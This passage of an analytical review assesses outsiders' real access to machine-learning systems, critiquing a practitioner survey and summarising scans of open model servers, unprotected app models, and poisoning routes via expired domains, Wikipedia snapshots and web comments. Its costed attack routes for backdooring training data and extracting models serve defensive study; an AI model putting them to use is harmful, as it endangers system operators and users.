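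Two other statements support this reading. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) puts output-only systems at about 10% in its discussion of model extraction. The slides for the paper's conference talk include the sentence "Often, output but not input is available."

The label matters because the researchers recommend more work on attackers who can submit an input but get no feedback, a situation they say some respondents reported. If the row is mislabelled, the survey contains hardly any such systems. The survey would instead support their other recommendation, to study what an attacker can learn from outputs alone.

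### The missing middle answer

The questionnaire offered three answers for each asset: "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all". The preprint by Grosse and colleagues reports all three, but the conference paper doesn't. The table gives both sets of figures as shares of all 271 respondents. The remaining respondents gave no answer.

| Asset | Preprint: third parties | Preprint: access control | Preprint: not accessible | Conference paper: open | Conference paper: closed |
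|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 26.9% | 44.6% | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Parameters | 7.7% | 25.8% | 49.8% | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Test data / inference inputs | 5.1% | 23.2% | 45.0% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 19.2% | 35.4% | 23.6% | 49.1% | 37.0% |

For training data and parameters, the conference paper counts the middle answer, "under access control", as "not accessible". The preprint took that answer to mean that particular outsiders, such as clients or business partners, might have access. The conference paper counts clients as insiders, so the change is consistent with its own definition. But readers can't tell from the 71.6% figure for closed training datasets that more than a third of the respondents it includes had chosen "under access control".

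Respondents may also have understood the middle answer in different ways. It fits both a dataset that business partners can open with a password and one on a company server that only employees can log in to.

For inputs and outputs, the preprint relied on one question, about whether "test data" were accessible. The conference paper instead cites questions about how many outputs a third party could observe and how many it could query.

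Dropping the question about test data was justified because many engineers would have taken the term to mean the evaluation set. The questionnaire listed "test data" next to "training data" without defining it, and a later question was about the share of test data that came from public sources. The replies suggest that engineers did read it this way, because only 5.1% of respondents had test data open to third parties, but about three times as many allowed third parties unlimited queries.

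The replacement questions are flawed too, because they don't define "a third party" and offer no answer for controlled access. An engineer whose paying customers query the system might well have counted them as third parties. The share of systems with open outputs, 49.1%, is close to the preprint's combined share for third parties and controlled access, 54.6%. Some systems that the conference paper treats as open to anyone may therefore be open only to customers.

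Inconsistent question numbers add to the uncertainty. The preprint's text cites question 26 for test data and question 25 for outputs, but its printed questionnaire reverses them. The conference paper mostly cites question 33 for queries and question 32 for outputs, but swaps them in one analysis. These may be harmless slips, but ruling out mislabelled figures would require the original data.

### How many systems each attack could reach

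Grosse and colleagues counted the systems that gave third parties the access each attack needs.

| Attack | Preprint: third parties only | Preprint: including access control | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 6.6% | 33.2% | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | 4.4% | 31.7% | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | 3.3% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | 4.1% | 26.6% | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | 5.5% | 31% | 35.3% |
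| Membership inference | 5.2% | 30.6% | 37.3% |
| Property inference | 4.8% | 28% | 4.8% |

The figures for attacks that need the training data or the parameters hardly changed, because both versions used the same questions about those assets. The figures for black-box evasion, model extraction and membership inference rose to more than six times their earlier values. Each of these three new figures is closer to the preprint's count with controlled access than to its count for third parties alone.

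The figures that include controlled access are approximate. The preprint counts 31% of systems as open to extraction under some form of access. Extraction requires submitting inputs, but only 28.3% of respondents reported test data that outsiders could reach in any way.

Changing the questions also reversed one finding. In the preprint, third parties could already get the parameters of more than half the systems open to extraction, so they had little reason to steal those models. In the conference paper, 35.3% of all systems offered queries and outputs but kept the parameters private, and only 4.1% offered all three. Extraction now looks like a practical concern for about a third of the sample.

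The 4.8% for property inference is probably too low in both versions because it includes only systems with open parameters, and later attacks work through a model's outputs. If those attacks are included, property inference could work against about as many systems as membership inference.

All these figures measure who has the access an attack needs. A classifier that anyone can query counts as open to evasion even if it resists every known attack.

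### Most poisoning papers assume more than most respondents allow

Few respondents gave third parties direct access to their training data, so Grosse and colleagues compared the share of training data that came from public sources with the share altered in published attacks. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in the survey they used, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacks altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 they altered less.

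About 30% of respondents used no public data. Another 20.4% got less than 10% of their data from public sources, and at most 10.7% got between 10% and 30%. A further 18% got more than half their data from public sources or didn't know the share. Grosse and colleagues conclude that most poisoning papers study a situation that is rare in practice.

The questionnaire may make this range look rarer than it is. Its answer options skipped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%", so someone with 20% public data had no correct answer. The 10.7% is a rough estimate that includes everyone who chose "25%–50%".

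The comparison also treats the share of data an attack needs to change as an exact match, when it is a minimum. An attacker who needs to change 10% of a dataset can do so if 60% of it is within reach. Such an attack could therefore work against up to 29% of the respondents' systems, counting those where the respondent didn't know how much was accessible. The researchers use the same reasoning when they estimate that an attack altering 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of the systems.

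Percentages may be the wrong measure, at least for language models. In the experiments described earlier, the number of poisoned documents predicted an attack's success better than their share of the training data did. A respondent who reported less than 1% public data might still have thousands of documents that strangers wrote.

### Very few queries, or no limit

Respondents also estimated how many queries a third party could make during the model's lifetime. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks need.

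| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | | |
| under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| no limit | 15.6% | | |
| no answer | 19.1% | | |

Of the 40 extraction papers, 25 need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues therefore call the papers' query budgets impractical and recommend attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

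However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against a system with no limit, so the relevant figure is the share of systems that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. About 29% allow 100 or more, 24% allow 1,000 or more, and 17% allow 100,000 or more. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 would therefore add only about 12% of the sample to its possible targets. It would also make the attack cheaper and harder to notice, which these percentages don't measure.

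According to the conference paper's conclusion, a black-box evasion attack with fewer than 100 queries could target 28.8–44.4% of the models. The lower figure counts the 78 respondents who allow at least 100 queries, because any such attack fits within their limits. The higher figure adds the "under 100" group, who may not allow enough queries. For example, an attack that needs 90 queries would fail against a system that allows 50.

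Excluding people who didn't answer this question raises the range to 36–55%. But the calculation is based only on the number of queries and doesn't account for whether the attacker sees any outputs. It also assumes that the limits apply to strangers and not just to customers.

The slides and the survey also count queries differently. The slides give the number an evasion attack needs "per attack point", meaning for each input the attacker wants the model to get wrong, while the survey asked for the total over the model's lifetime. A system that allows 1,000 queries in total would permit only two evasion attacks that need 500 each. Extraction doesn't have this problem, because its query count is the total needed to copy the model.

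### An answer nobody could give

The conference paper reports that 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, but the printed question had no option for none. The lowest was "<10".

The researchers probably relabelled that option. When they compare query limits with the size of the model's inputs, they mention three groups who allowed "less than 10 queries", which together make up 26.3% of the sample. That is more than the 15.5% listed as allowing under 100, so the "under 100" row must cover answers between 10 and 100, and the "none" row must include people who chose "<10".

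The lowest option for the number of queries was "<10", so some of the systems listed as closed may accept up to nine. That is too few for most extraction attacks, but an attacker who prepares an evasive input on a substitute model needs only one. The share of systems that allow a five-query attack could be anywhere from 44% to 81%, depending on how many people chose "<10" to mean zero. The question about observable outputs had the same lowest option, so the 37% of systems listed as having closed outputs may also include some that show a few.

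The conference paper also gives two figures for models that third parties can't query, 48.1% and 36.5%. It cites the same question for both, so they can't both be simple counts of the answers. The first leaves about 12% of respondents without an answer, and the second leaves 19%.

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents only for "educated guesses" from this part of the questionnaire onwards. They replaced a question about test data, which had an ambiguous answer, with a clearer one that respondents could answer by guessing. Server logs would be more reliable than guesses for systems already in use, but they didn't collect any.

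### Small models need fewer queries

The protection from a limit of 100 queries depends on the model. As shown earlier, an attacker can copy a linear model with 50 features in only 51 queries if it returns exact scores, while copying an image classifier may take many thousands. Among respondents, 27.2% worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features, and about as many worked with 100 to 1,000.

The survey didn't ask what type of model people used or whether it returned scores or only labels. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask about output detail but dropped the question because test respondents found it too specific for some kinds of system. The researchers found no significant correlation between the size of a model's inputs and the number of queries its operator allowed, so operators with small, easily copied models don't seem to have set noticeably stricter limits.

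### Sampling error and security knowledge

Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which is correct for a share near 50% in a random sample. For a small share, such as the 4.1% (11 people) open to white-box evasion, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 7%.

The margin doesn't cover errors from how people joined the survey or understood the questions. Members of a Slack group on machine-learning security may work on better-protected systems than other engineers, or know more about gaps in security. Changing the question moved the figure for black-box evasion by 30 percentage points, five times the stated margin.

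The respondents also described only the channels they knew about. An engineer may not know, for example, that a colleague left a test server open to the internet. The researchers acknowledge that actual exposure may be higher than they reported.

They also tested whether people with more security experience gave outsiders less access. They found no significant link between years of work in AI, security or AI security and access to the training data, parameters or outputs, or the number of queries allowed. They conclude that security isn't the main influence on access and that making systems safer will require regulation.

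The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers tested 56 correlations, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false positives. With roughly 210 answers, only a correlation stronger than about 0.22 could pass it. In the preprint, which used a looser threshold, larger and more experienced companies restricted outputs more, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.18. Both correlations were too weak to pass the stricter threshold, so the survey rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

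Even a reliable finding of no link would be weak evidence about whether security knowledge matters in decisions about access, because the person who filled in the questionnaire often won't have made those decisions. A bank might keep its fraud model private and a translation company might open its model to the public, both for commercial reasons, whatever their engineers know about attacks. The researchers suggest that business models and industries may explain access better. They asked about industry but published no breakdown of access by industry.

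People with more years in AI, and companies further along in using it, differed from the others in one way: they took less of their data from public sources.

### Public data inside closed datasets

Grosse and colleagues examined how many closed datasets outsiders might still influence through public sources, using respondents who had answered "not accessible at all" for their training data. The published percentages correspond to 121 people, so this analysis leaves out the "under access control" group, which the conference paper elsewhere counts as closed.

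Of the 121 datasets that nobody outside the company could open, at least 51 (42%) got 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 21 of those got more than half. Another 57 used no public data, and the remaining 13 either used less than 1% or had no usable figure.

Not all of that material is open to tampering. A public source might be a file of official statistics that only a government office can edit, or a forum where anyone can post. Both counted as "public sources (e.g., Internet)" in the questionnaire, which had no questions about when the company collected the data or how it checked them. The 42% is better understood as the share of closed datasets where this kind of poisoning deserves investigation.

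### Models that somebody else trained

Almost half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Outsiders therefore have two ways to get around a private parameter file.

The supplier of the original model may have planted a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The supplier doesn't need access to the company's training data to do this, but someone still has to put the trigger in the finished system's input. Of the 32 backdoor papers in the comparison, 12 studied a victim who fine-tunes somebody else's model.

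The other route is open to anyone if the original model is public, because an attacker can use that model as a substitute when designing evasive inputs. The attack may fail because fine-tuning changes the parameters, but the public model is a much better substitute than one trained from scratch. An engineer whose company fine-tunes a public model could still truthfully answer that the fine-tuned model's parameters are "not accessible at all".

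Grosse and colleagues didn't ask which third-party models respondents used or whether the weights were public, so the results don't show how many of the 48.1% are exposed in this way. Open-source code was used by 88.8% of respondents. Researchers have shown that a tampered library can damage a model by changing the order of its training data or its initial weights. Grosse and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because the attacker must first get the altered library onto the developer's machine.

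### Other surveys

The access questions grew out of an earlier study by much the same team. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 139 practitioners rated how relevant various attacks were to their work and explained why. Those who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the training data (14 mentions). Those who dismissed evasion also most often cited a lack of access to the necessary data (11 mentions).

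The 2023 survey partly supports the first group, since only 6.6% of respondents made their training data directly available to third parties, although the use of public sources makes this support less clear. The survey fits the second group less well, because third parties could query about 40% of the models by the conference paper's count. Five respondents in the earlier survey also misunderstood evasion, dismissing it because of the quality of their training data, which evasion doesn't alter.

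That survey also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Ratings of concern are therefore a poor substitute for questions about access. In the same survey, 17.3% of respondents reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only 3.6% described an attack on the machine learning itself.

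More recent surveys of practitioners have been much smaller and have had other aims. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no significant difference. With only 12 respondents, one or two different answers could change these results. The study's hypotheses concern worries, training and company policies, not who can reach a model.

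In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven employees of one small company to rate three methods for finding security threats in systems that use language models. The researchers had first applied the methods to the company's own software, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. They drew a diagram of its 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. A diagram like this can reveal access that a questionnaire would miss, but it takes far more work and covers only one system.

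Neither study was designed to measure how many models outsiders can reach, so neither can show whether the proportions from 2023 still hold. The spread of language models is a reason to doubt that they do. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and many companies now build products on a model that another company trains and runs. An engineer at such a company may not know who can reach the training data or parameters.

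The questions about inputs would need rewriting too. The system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied uses a language model to process customers' emails and PDF attachments, yet the engineer in charge might reasonably report that third parties cannot query it. A new survey would have to ask separately whose documents, messages and web pages a model reads.

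## Scans of systems that are already running

Unlike a survey, a scan can find access that a system's operators don't know about. Researchers connect to machines, unpack apps or look up web addresses, and record what a stranger can get. But a scan mostly finds systems that respond to strangers, so it can count those systems but can't show what share of all systems they are. It also usually covers only one or two of the four assets.

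### Model servers without a login

Anyone with a fairly powerful computer can download a language model and run it with free software such as Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests without a login. This is harmless if only the owner's computer can connect, but if that computer also accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched a commercial index of internet-connected machines for Ollama and 14 other programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 exposed services. An exposed service may still require a login, so they sampled services running 13 of the programs and sent them requests without logging in. The last column of the table shows each sample's response rate multiplied by the number of services found for that program.

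| Program | Services found | Responded without a login | Estimated number that would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 80.5% | 125,000 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 1.3% | 370 |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 0.3% | 70 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 14.0% | 3,400 |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 11.2% | 1,700 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 16.2% | 1,600 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 2.8% | 170 |
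| five smaller programs | 9,261 | 0.5% to 80.6% | 580 |
| two untested programs | 8,292 | | |

In the Ollama sample, 309 of 384 servers (80.5%) responded to at least one request. The paper's text describes the 80.5% as a share of requests, but it must be a share of servers, because no single type of request got a response from more than 75.3% of them. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between about 76% and 84%, or 119,000 to 131,000 Ollama servers. The other 12 programs add about 8,000 services. The headline count is therefore about 2.4 times the number of services that would have responded to a stranger.

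Open WebUI accounts for much of the difference. It is a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, and only 2 of the 381 sampled copies responded. Hou and colleagues suggest that the rest either show strangers only a web page or protect the functions behind it. An Ollama server that doesn't respond may be protected too, or it may have been switched off since the index last recorded it.

### Why 320,102 services are not 320,102 models

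Some of the programs are general tools for developers. Programmers use Jupyter Notebook to run Python code and FastAPI to build web services. Together they make up 29,057 of the entries, or 9%, and none of these has to contain a language model. Jupyter is still a concern, because a stranger who can run code on a machine may reach any model files and training data stored there.

The index also lists some machines many times. For example, 6,206 entries under one domain name lead to two addresses. Hou and colleagues think a hosting company reused the same installation repeatedly. A decoy server that imitates many products to attract attackers would produce a similar pattern. Most of the repeated entries they describe belong to programs such as ComfyUI, Jan and vLLM, so the estimate for Ollama is probably less affected.

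The scan also missed programs outside the list of 15 and servers that had never been indexed. It couldn't reach machines inside company networks. Outsiders can't reach those machines either, but every employee might be able to.

### What a response proves

Hou and colleagues also recorded which requests the 384 Ollama servers responded to.

| Request | Servers that responded |
|---|---|
| List the installed models | 75.3% |
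| Download another model | 66.7% |
| Generate text | 57.3% |
| Upload a model to an online library | 54.2% |
| Delete a model | 28.4% |
| Create a model | 8.6% |
| State the version of Ollama | 2.3% |

The deletion figure doesn't show that strangers could delete models from 28.4% of the servers. The researchers say they sent only "non-destructive, read-only" requests, which rules out any request that would actually delete a model. The servers may have replied that no such model existed or that the request was incomplete. Such a reply suggests that the server doesn't require a login first, but doesn't prove that a proper request would have succeeded. The same doubt applies to downloading, uploading and creating models.

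The low figures are just as hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues attribute the 2.3% for version numbers to better protection, but few operators would hide the version number while letting strangers generate text. The figure is more likely due to how the researchers made or classified their requests.

The evidence is stronger for text generation and model lists, because a useful response is itself the access being measured. However, the paper gives two figures for each and doesn't explain the difference. Exposure of model lists is 75.3% in one place and 70.6% in the table of security risks, while exposure of text generation is 57.3% in one place and about 45% in the table. Scaled up, the text-generation figures imply that somewhere between 70,000 and 89,000 Ollama servers would have generated text for anyone, before allowing for sampling error.

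Most of these servers probably run models that anyone can download, so a stranger has little reason to extract them. The stranger can still use the server's hardware for free and, if uploading works, copy any private model on it. The ability to create and delete models would be more serious, because a stranger could then replace the model that the server's regular users rely on and so plant a backdoor without changing any training data.

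Some servers also reveal other people's requests. Of 375 sampled copies of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, 25 showed strangers the history of earlier jobs, including their results. Only 12 accepted new jobs, so on some servers a stranger could read inputs and outputs but not submit anything.

About 40% of all the services, or 129,811, used unencrypted connections. Anyone who controls part of the network between a user and such a server can read and change the inputs and outputs, even if the server requires a login.

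### Scans from 2026

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, used a stricter test for open models, counting a server only if it accepted a connection, gave a reply typical of a known program, and returned details of a model. Hou and colleagues' total of 320,102 roughly corresponds to the second check, and their figure for model lists to the third.

Xie and colleagues applied the test to 281.9 million devices in 73 countries and regions and confirmed one open Ollama server. About 7.1 million of the devices exposed more ordinary services, such as remote login or web pages. Most of the devices were home routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, which seldom run language models, and the researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that open models are rare. They also warn operators that a login on a chat page is no protection if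 outsiders can connect directly to the model server behind it.

A commercial scan from September 2026 produced a larger but less certain number. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server requires before it sends anything. The other 98% are not necessarily open, because a site can send its own login page first and check the password afterwards. Mysterium VPN also sells privacy software, so it benefits from worrying figures.

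The lower total also does not show that operators have become more careful since April 2025, because such counts depend heavily on which programs the researchers include. Leaving out Ollama alone would have halved the 2025 total. The sample of 384 Ollama servers is still the better basis for an estimate, although it is more than a year and a half old.

### Models that ship inside apps

Many phone apps contain their own models, so they can recognise a face or read a bank card without sending the picture to a server. Everyone who installs such an app receives the parameters. The developer can encrypt the file, but the phone has to decrypt it to run the model, and an attacker can run the app on their own phone.

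Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, unpacked 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all. Encrypted data look random, so they treated a model as protected if its bytes were almost perfectly random. They didn't count files with only their labels obscured as protected, because a thief can still run such a model.

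The 41% depends on the mix of stores. About three quarters of the apps with models came from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, where 66% of such apps used encryption. On Google Play only 26% did, so about three in four such apps there were probably unprotected at the time.

The researchers then ran 82 of the apps with encrypted models and tried to copy the decrypted models from the phone's memory. They couldn't get the model to run in 53 of the apps, often because the app required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29, or 62%, although the paper reports 66%.

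Many apps license the same models from specialist companies, so those 18 successes affected 347 apps with the same models and protection. Including the 602 unprotected apps, an outsider could probably read the parameters of models in 949 of the 1,468 apps, or 65%. The true figure may be higher because the researchers deliberately used simple methods and tested only a fraction of the encrypted models.

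More than half of the 1,468 apps included liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Banks and lenders use it to verify new customers. A fraudster who has a liveness model's parameters can use them for white-box evasion. One encrypted liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so a single leak would weaken all 81.

Later figures are more striking but narrower in scope. *THEMIS* (2025) examined 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that contained models in the TensorFlow Lite format. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones, so 98.5% were readable as shipped. The study's tool also recovered about 90% of the encrypted models.

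This doesn't show that protection has got worse. The later study looked at one file format, in categories of apps likely to process images, and recognised models by their usual file names. A developer who encrypts a model may also rename it, in which case the study would miss it. Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 whose model files followed no clear naming convention. They also counted apps, whereas the later study counted models. Counted by model, their data give 4,254 unprotected out of 6,522, or 65% (the paper says 77%).

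Apple's operating systems also come with hundreds of models, for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs and could read the parameters in 368 of them. These counts don't give the share of Apple's models that are readable, because the same model often appears on several devices and is counted each time. The researchers' software also recognised only some storage formats, so the files it could not read were not necessarily encrypted. The count of readable files may also be too high. Of the 281 readable weight files, 43 passed the test only because the sampled values were all identical, which is weak evidence that they were weights.

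Reading these files is much easier than changing them on someone else's device. On a test device without Apple's usual restrictions, Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes of one model and changed its answer on 7 of 8 test inputs. To do the same on a victim's device, an attacker would need control over how it starts up. *THEMIS* put altered models back into 327 of the 403 Android apps to add a hidden mark of ownership. An attacker who did this would still have to persuade people to install the altered app.

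Six years after the first of these scans, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, still report that the available defences give only partial protection and reduce speed or convenience. Developers may also overlook this kind of access. Only 7.7% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey said that third parties could reach their parameters, and an engineer whose model is on many phones might well have answered "not accessible".

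### Training pictures at expired addresses

Image datasets are especially vulnerable to the domain-buying attack mentioned earlier. Many large ones are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Anyone who buys a domain after its owner stops paying for it can therefore supply a different picture under the old caption.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each dataset had become available in this way. The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the size of the dataset.

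| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

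Older datasets have a larger share of their images on expired domains, because the domains' owners have had more time to let them lapse, but these datasets are also much smaller. An attacker with $1,000 could replace a higher percentage of PubFig than of LAION-2B-en, but could replace over a thousand times as many images in LAION-2B-en. As with poisoned documents in language-model training data, the percentage alone is a misleading measure of the risk.

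For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. To test what such an attacker could do, the researchers altered only 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

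The attack also requires someone to download the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset's list, returned an error message to every visitor and watched the traffic. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even new datasets were vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000, because collecting the list had taken almost a year and some domains had expired in that time.

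The researchers checked whether anyone had done this before them by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. This check can miss an attacker who changes a picture only slightly, and it doesn't cover the years since.

### What the maintainers changed

The obvious defence is to publish a fingerprint of every picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file's contents change. Six of the ten datasets in the original study added fingerprints after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added an option for checking the fingerprints to the most popular download tool.

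Fingerprints protect a dataset's users only if the publisher provides them and downloaders check them. Two older face datasets had published fingerprints for years, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them. Three datasets released after the researchers' warning still had no fingerprints.

Checking also discards good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million had changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing by a website. A developer who requires exact matches therefore loses more than half of the pictures still online, which creates a strong incentive to skip the check.

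### Edits just before a snapshot

Attackers can also exploit Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, not on the live site. A bad edit that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently.

Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues used past edits to estimate how often an attacker could change an article shortly before it was copied and have the change survive until then. Their conservative estimate was 6.5% of articles for English. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often easier to predict, and models for those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

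These figures describe how likely an edit is to survive. Nobody could replace 6.5% of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia would block an account that vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. An attacker who only wants to change a few hundred articles has a much better chance, and can try again if an editor undoes the change too early. The researchers never edited anything, so they based their estimate on how quickly volunteers undid other people's changes.

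They suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 89% of them from a badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The Wikimedia researchers they told acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

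### From the comment box to the training set

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set for language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of that archive strangers could add text to through comment sections.

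They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. To see whether a planted comment would reach a training set, they replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the same kind of software that developers use. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Only 5.5% of the surviving pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives

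$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

so a comment attempted on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. The filters remove far more than anything else, but they judge the page as a whole. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set, which was enough in the experiments described earlier, would take about 190,000 attempts, including those on pages without a comment section. An attacker who posted only where comments are possible would need about 6,300 successful posts. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, so neither number accounts for moderators, spam filters or sites that require an account. They also tested only one set of quality filters, and stricter ones would let less through.

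The same analysis ruled out advertising as another route into the training data. Advertisers can put text on many websites, but the programs that archive pages don't normally capture the text of automated advertisements.

People have already put deliberately bad text into these archives by running their own websites. Some opponents of AI run "tarpits", which trap data-collecting programs in an endless maze of generated pages, or services that supply plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) checked three such sites that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 different documents from them in Common Crawl. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl.

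The 500 documents are only loosely comparable to the 250 used to plant a backdoor, because those 250 all trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, while a tarpit produces varied nonsense. The search covered only three known sites, so the real total is probably higher.

The filters did not reliably catch bad content. Zhang and colleagues found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code from one poisoning service, but 93.6% of it passed a public filtering process for training data, almost as much as genuine code (95.0%). The same kind of filtering removed most of the tarpit text, but 91.9% passed after the researchers made a small change to its punctuation. A document's presence in an archive doesn't prove that any company trained on it, but standard filters can't be relied on to remove it.

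### Text that deployed models will read

Outsiders can also leave text online for already-trained models to read. The search of 1.2 billion addresses described at the beginning found 11,700 web pages with planted instructions, or at most about one page in 100,000. Comment sections appear on about one page in 30, so pages where outsiders could leave text for a model are thousands of times more common than pages where they are known to have tried it.

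A search of public pages misses most of what assistants read, including emails, shared documents and private messages, where an attacker can target one person's assistant. It also doesn't show which of the pages any model has opened. The number of planted instructions it finds measures what people have tried in public, but is a poor guide to how many deployed systems accept text from strangers.

Some models can be reached so easily that no count is needed to show it. Anyone who knows an iPhone's number can send it a text message without a login or access to the phone, and a model may then sort that message. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into 20 messages and changed how the Indian-English version of Apple's filter classified 13 of them. Even without alteration, 8 or 9 of 10 phishing messages that the researchers wrote themselves were classified as ordinary business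 messages. These rates are rough because the samples were small, and the researchers tested the models in isolation, so the results don't show whether the messages would have reached someone's inbox.

### Keys and licences

Server scans count a service that requires a login as closed, even though anyone who has another customer's key can use it. A key is a secret code that a program sends to identify the customer. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and Hou and colleagues warn that some exposed ComfyUI servers may reveal keys for commercial models.

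App developers are careless with a similar credential, the licence file that companies selling face-recognition models often supply. The software checks this file before it decrypts the model. Sun and colleagues found that developers usually shipped the file unprotected inside the app, where anyone could copy it. In 60 cases, several companies' apps used the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use, which gives developers a reason to copy a licence. Some of the sharing may have been legitimate, for example if one contractor built apps for several clients.

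Counts of leaked keys in public code have a similar weakness. A search can recognise the format of a key, but the owner may have already cancelled it, or it may be a made-up example from a tutorial. Only the provider can safely check whether a key works, because anyone else would have to use it on the owner's account. A working key usually gives only the access the customer had, which for most commercial models means submitting inputs and reading outputs at the customer's expense. It can still help an attacker, because the provider's records will show the customer instead of the attacker, and someone with stolen keys to many accounts can get around a query limit that applies to each account.

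## Incidents and the access that attackers actually used

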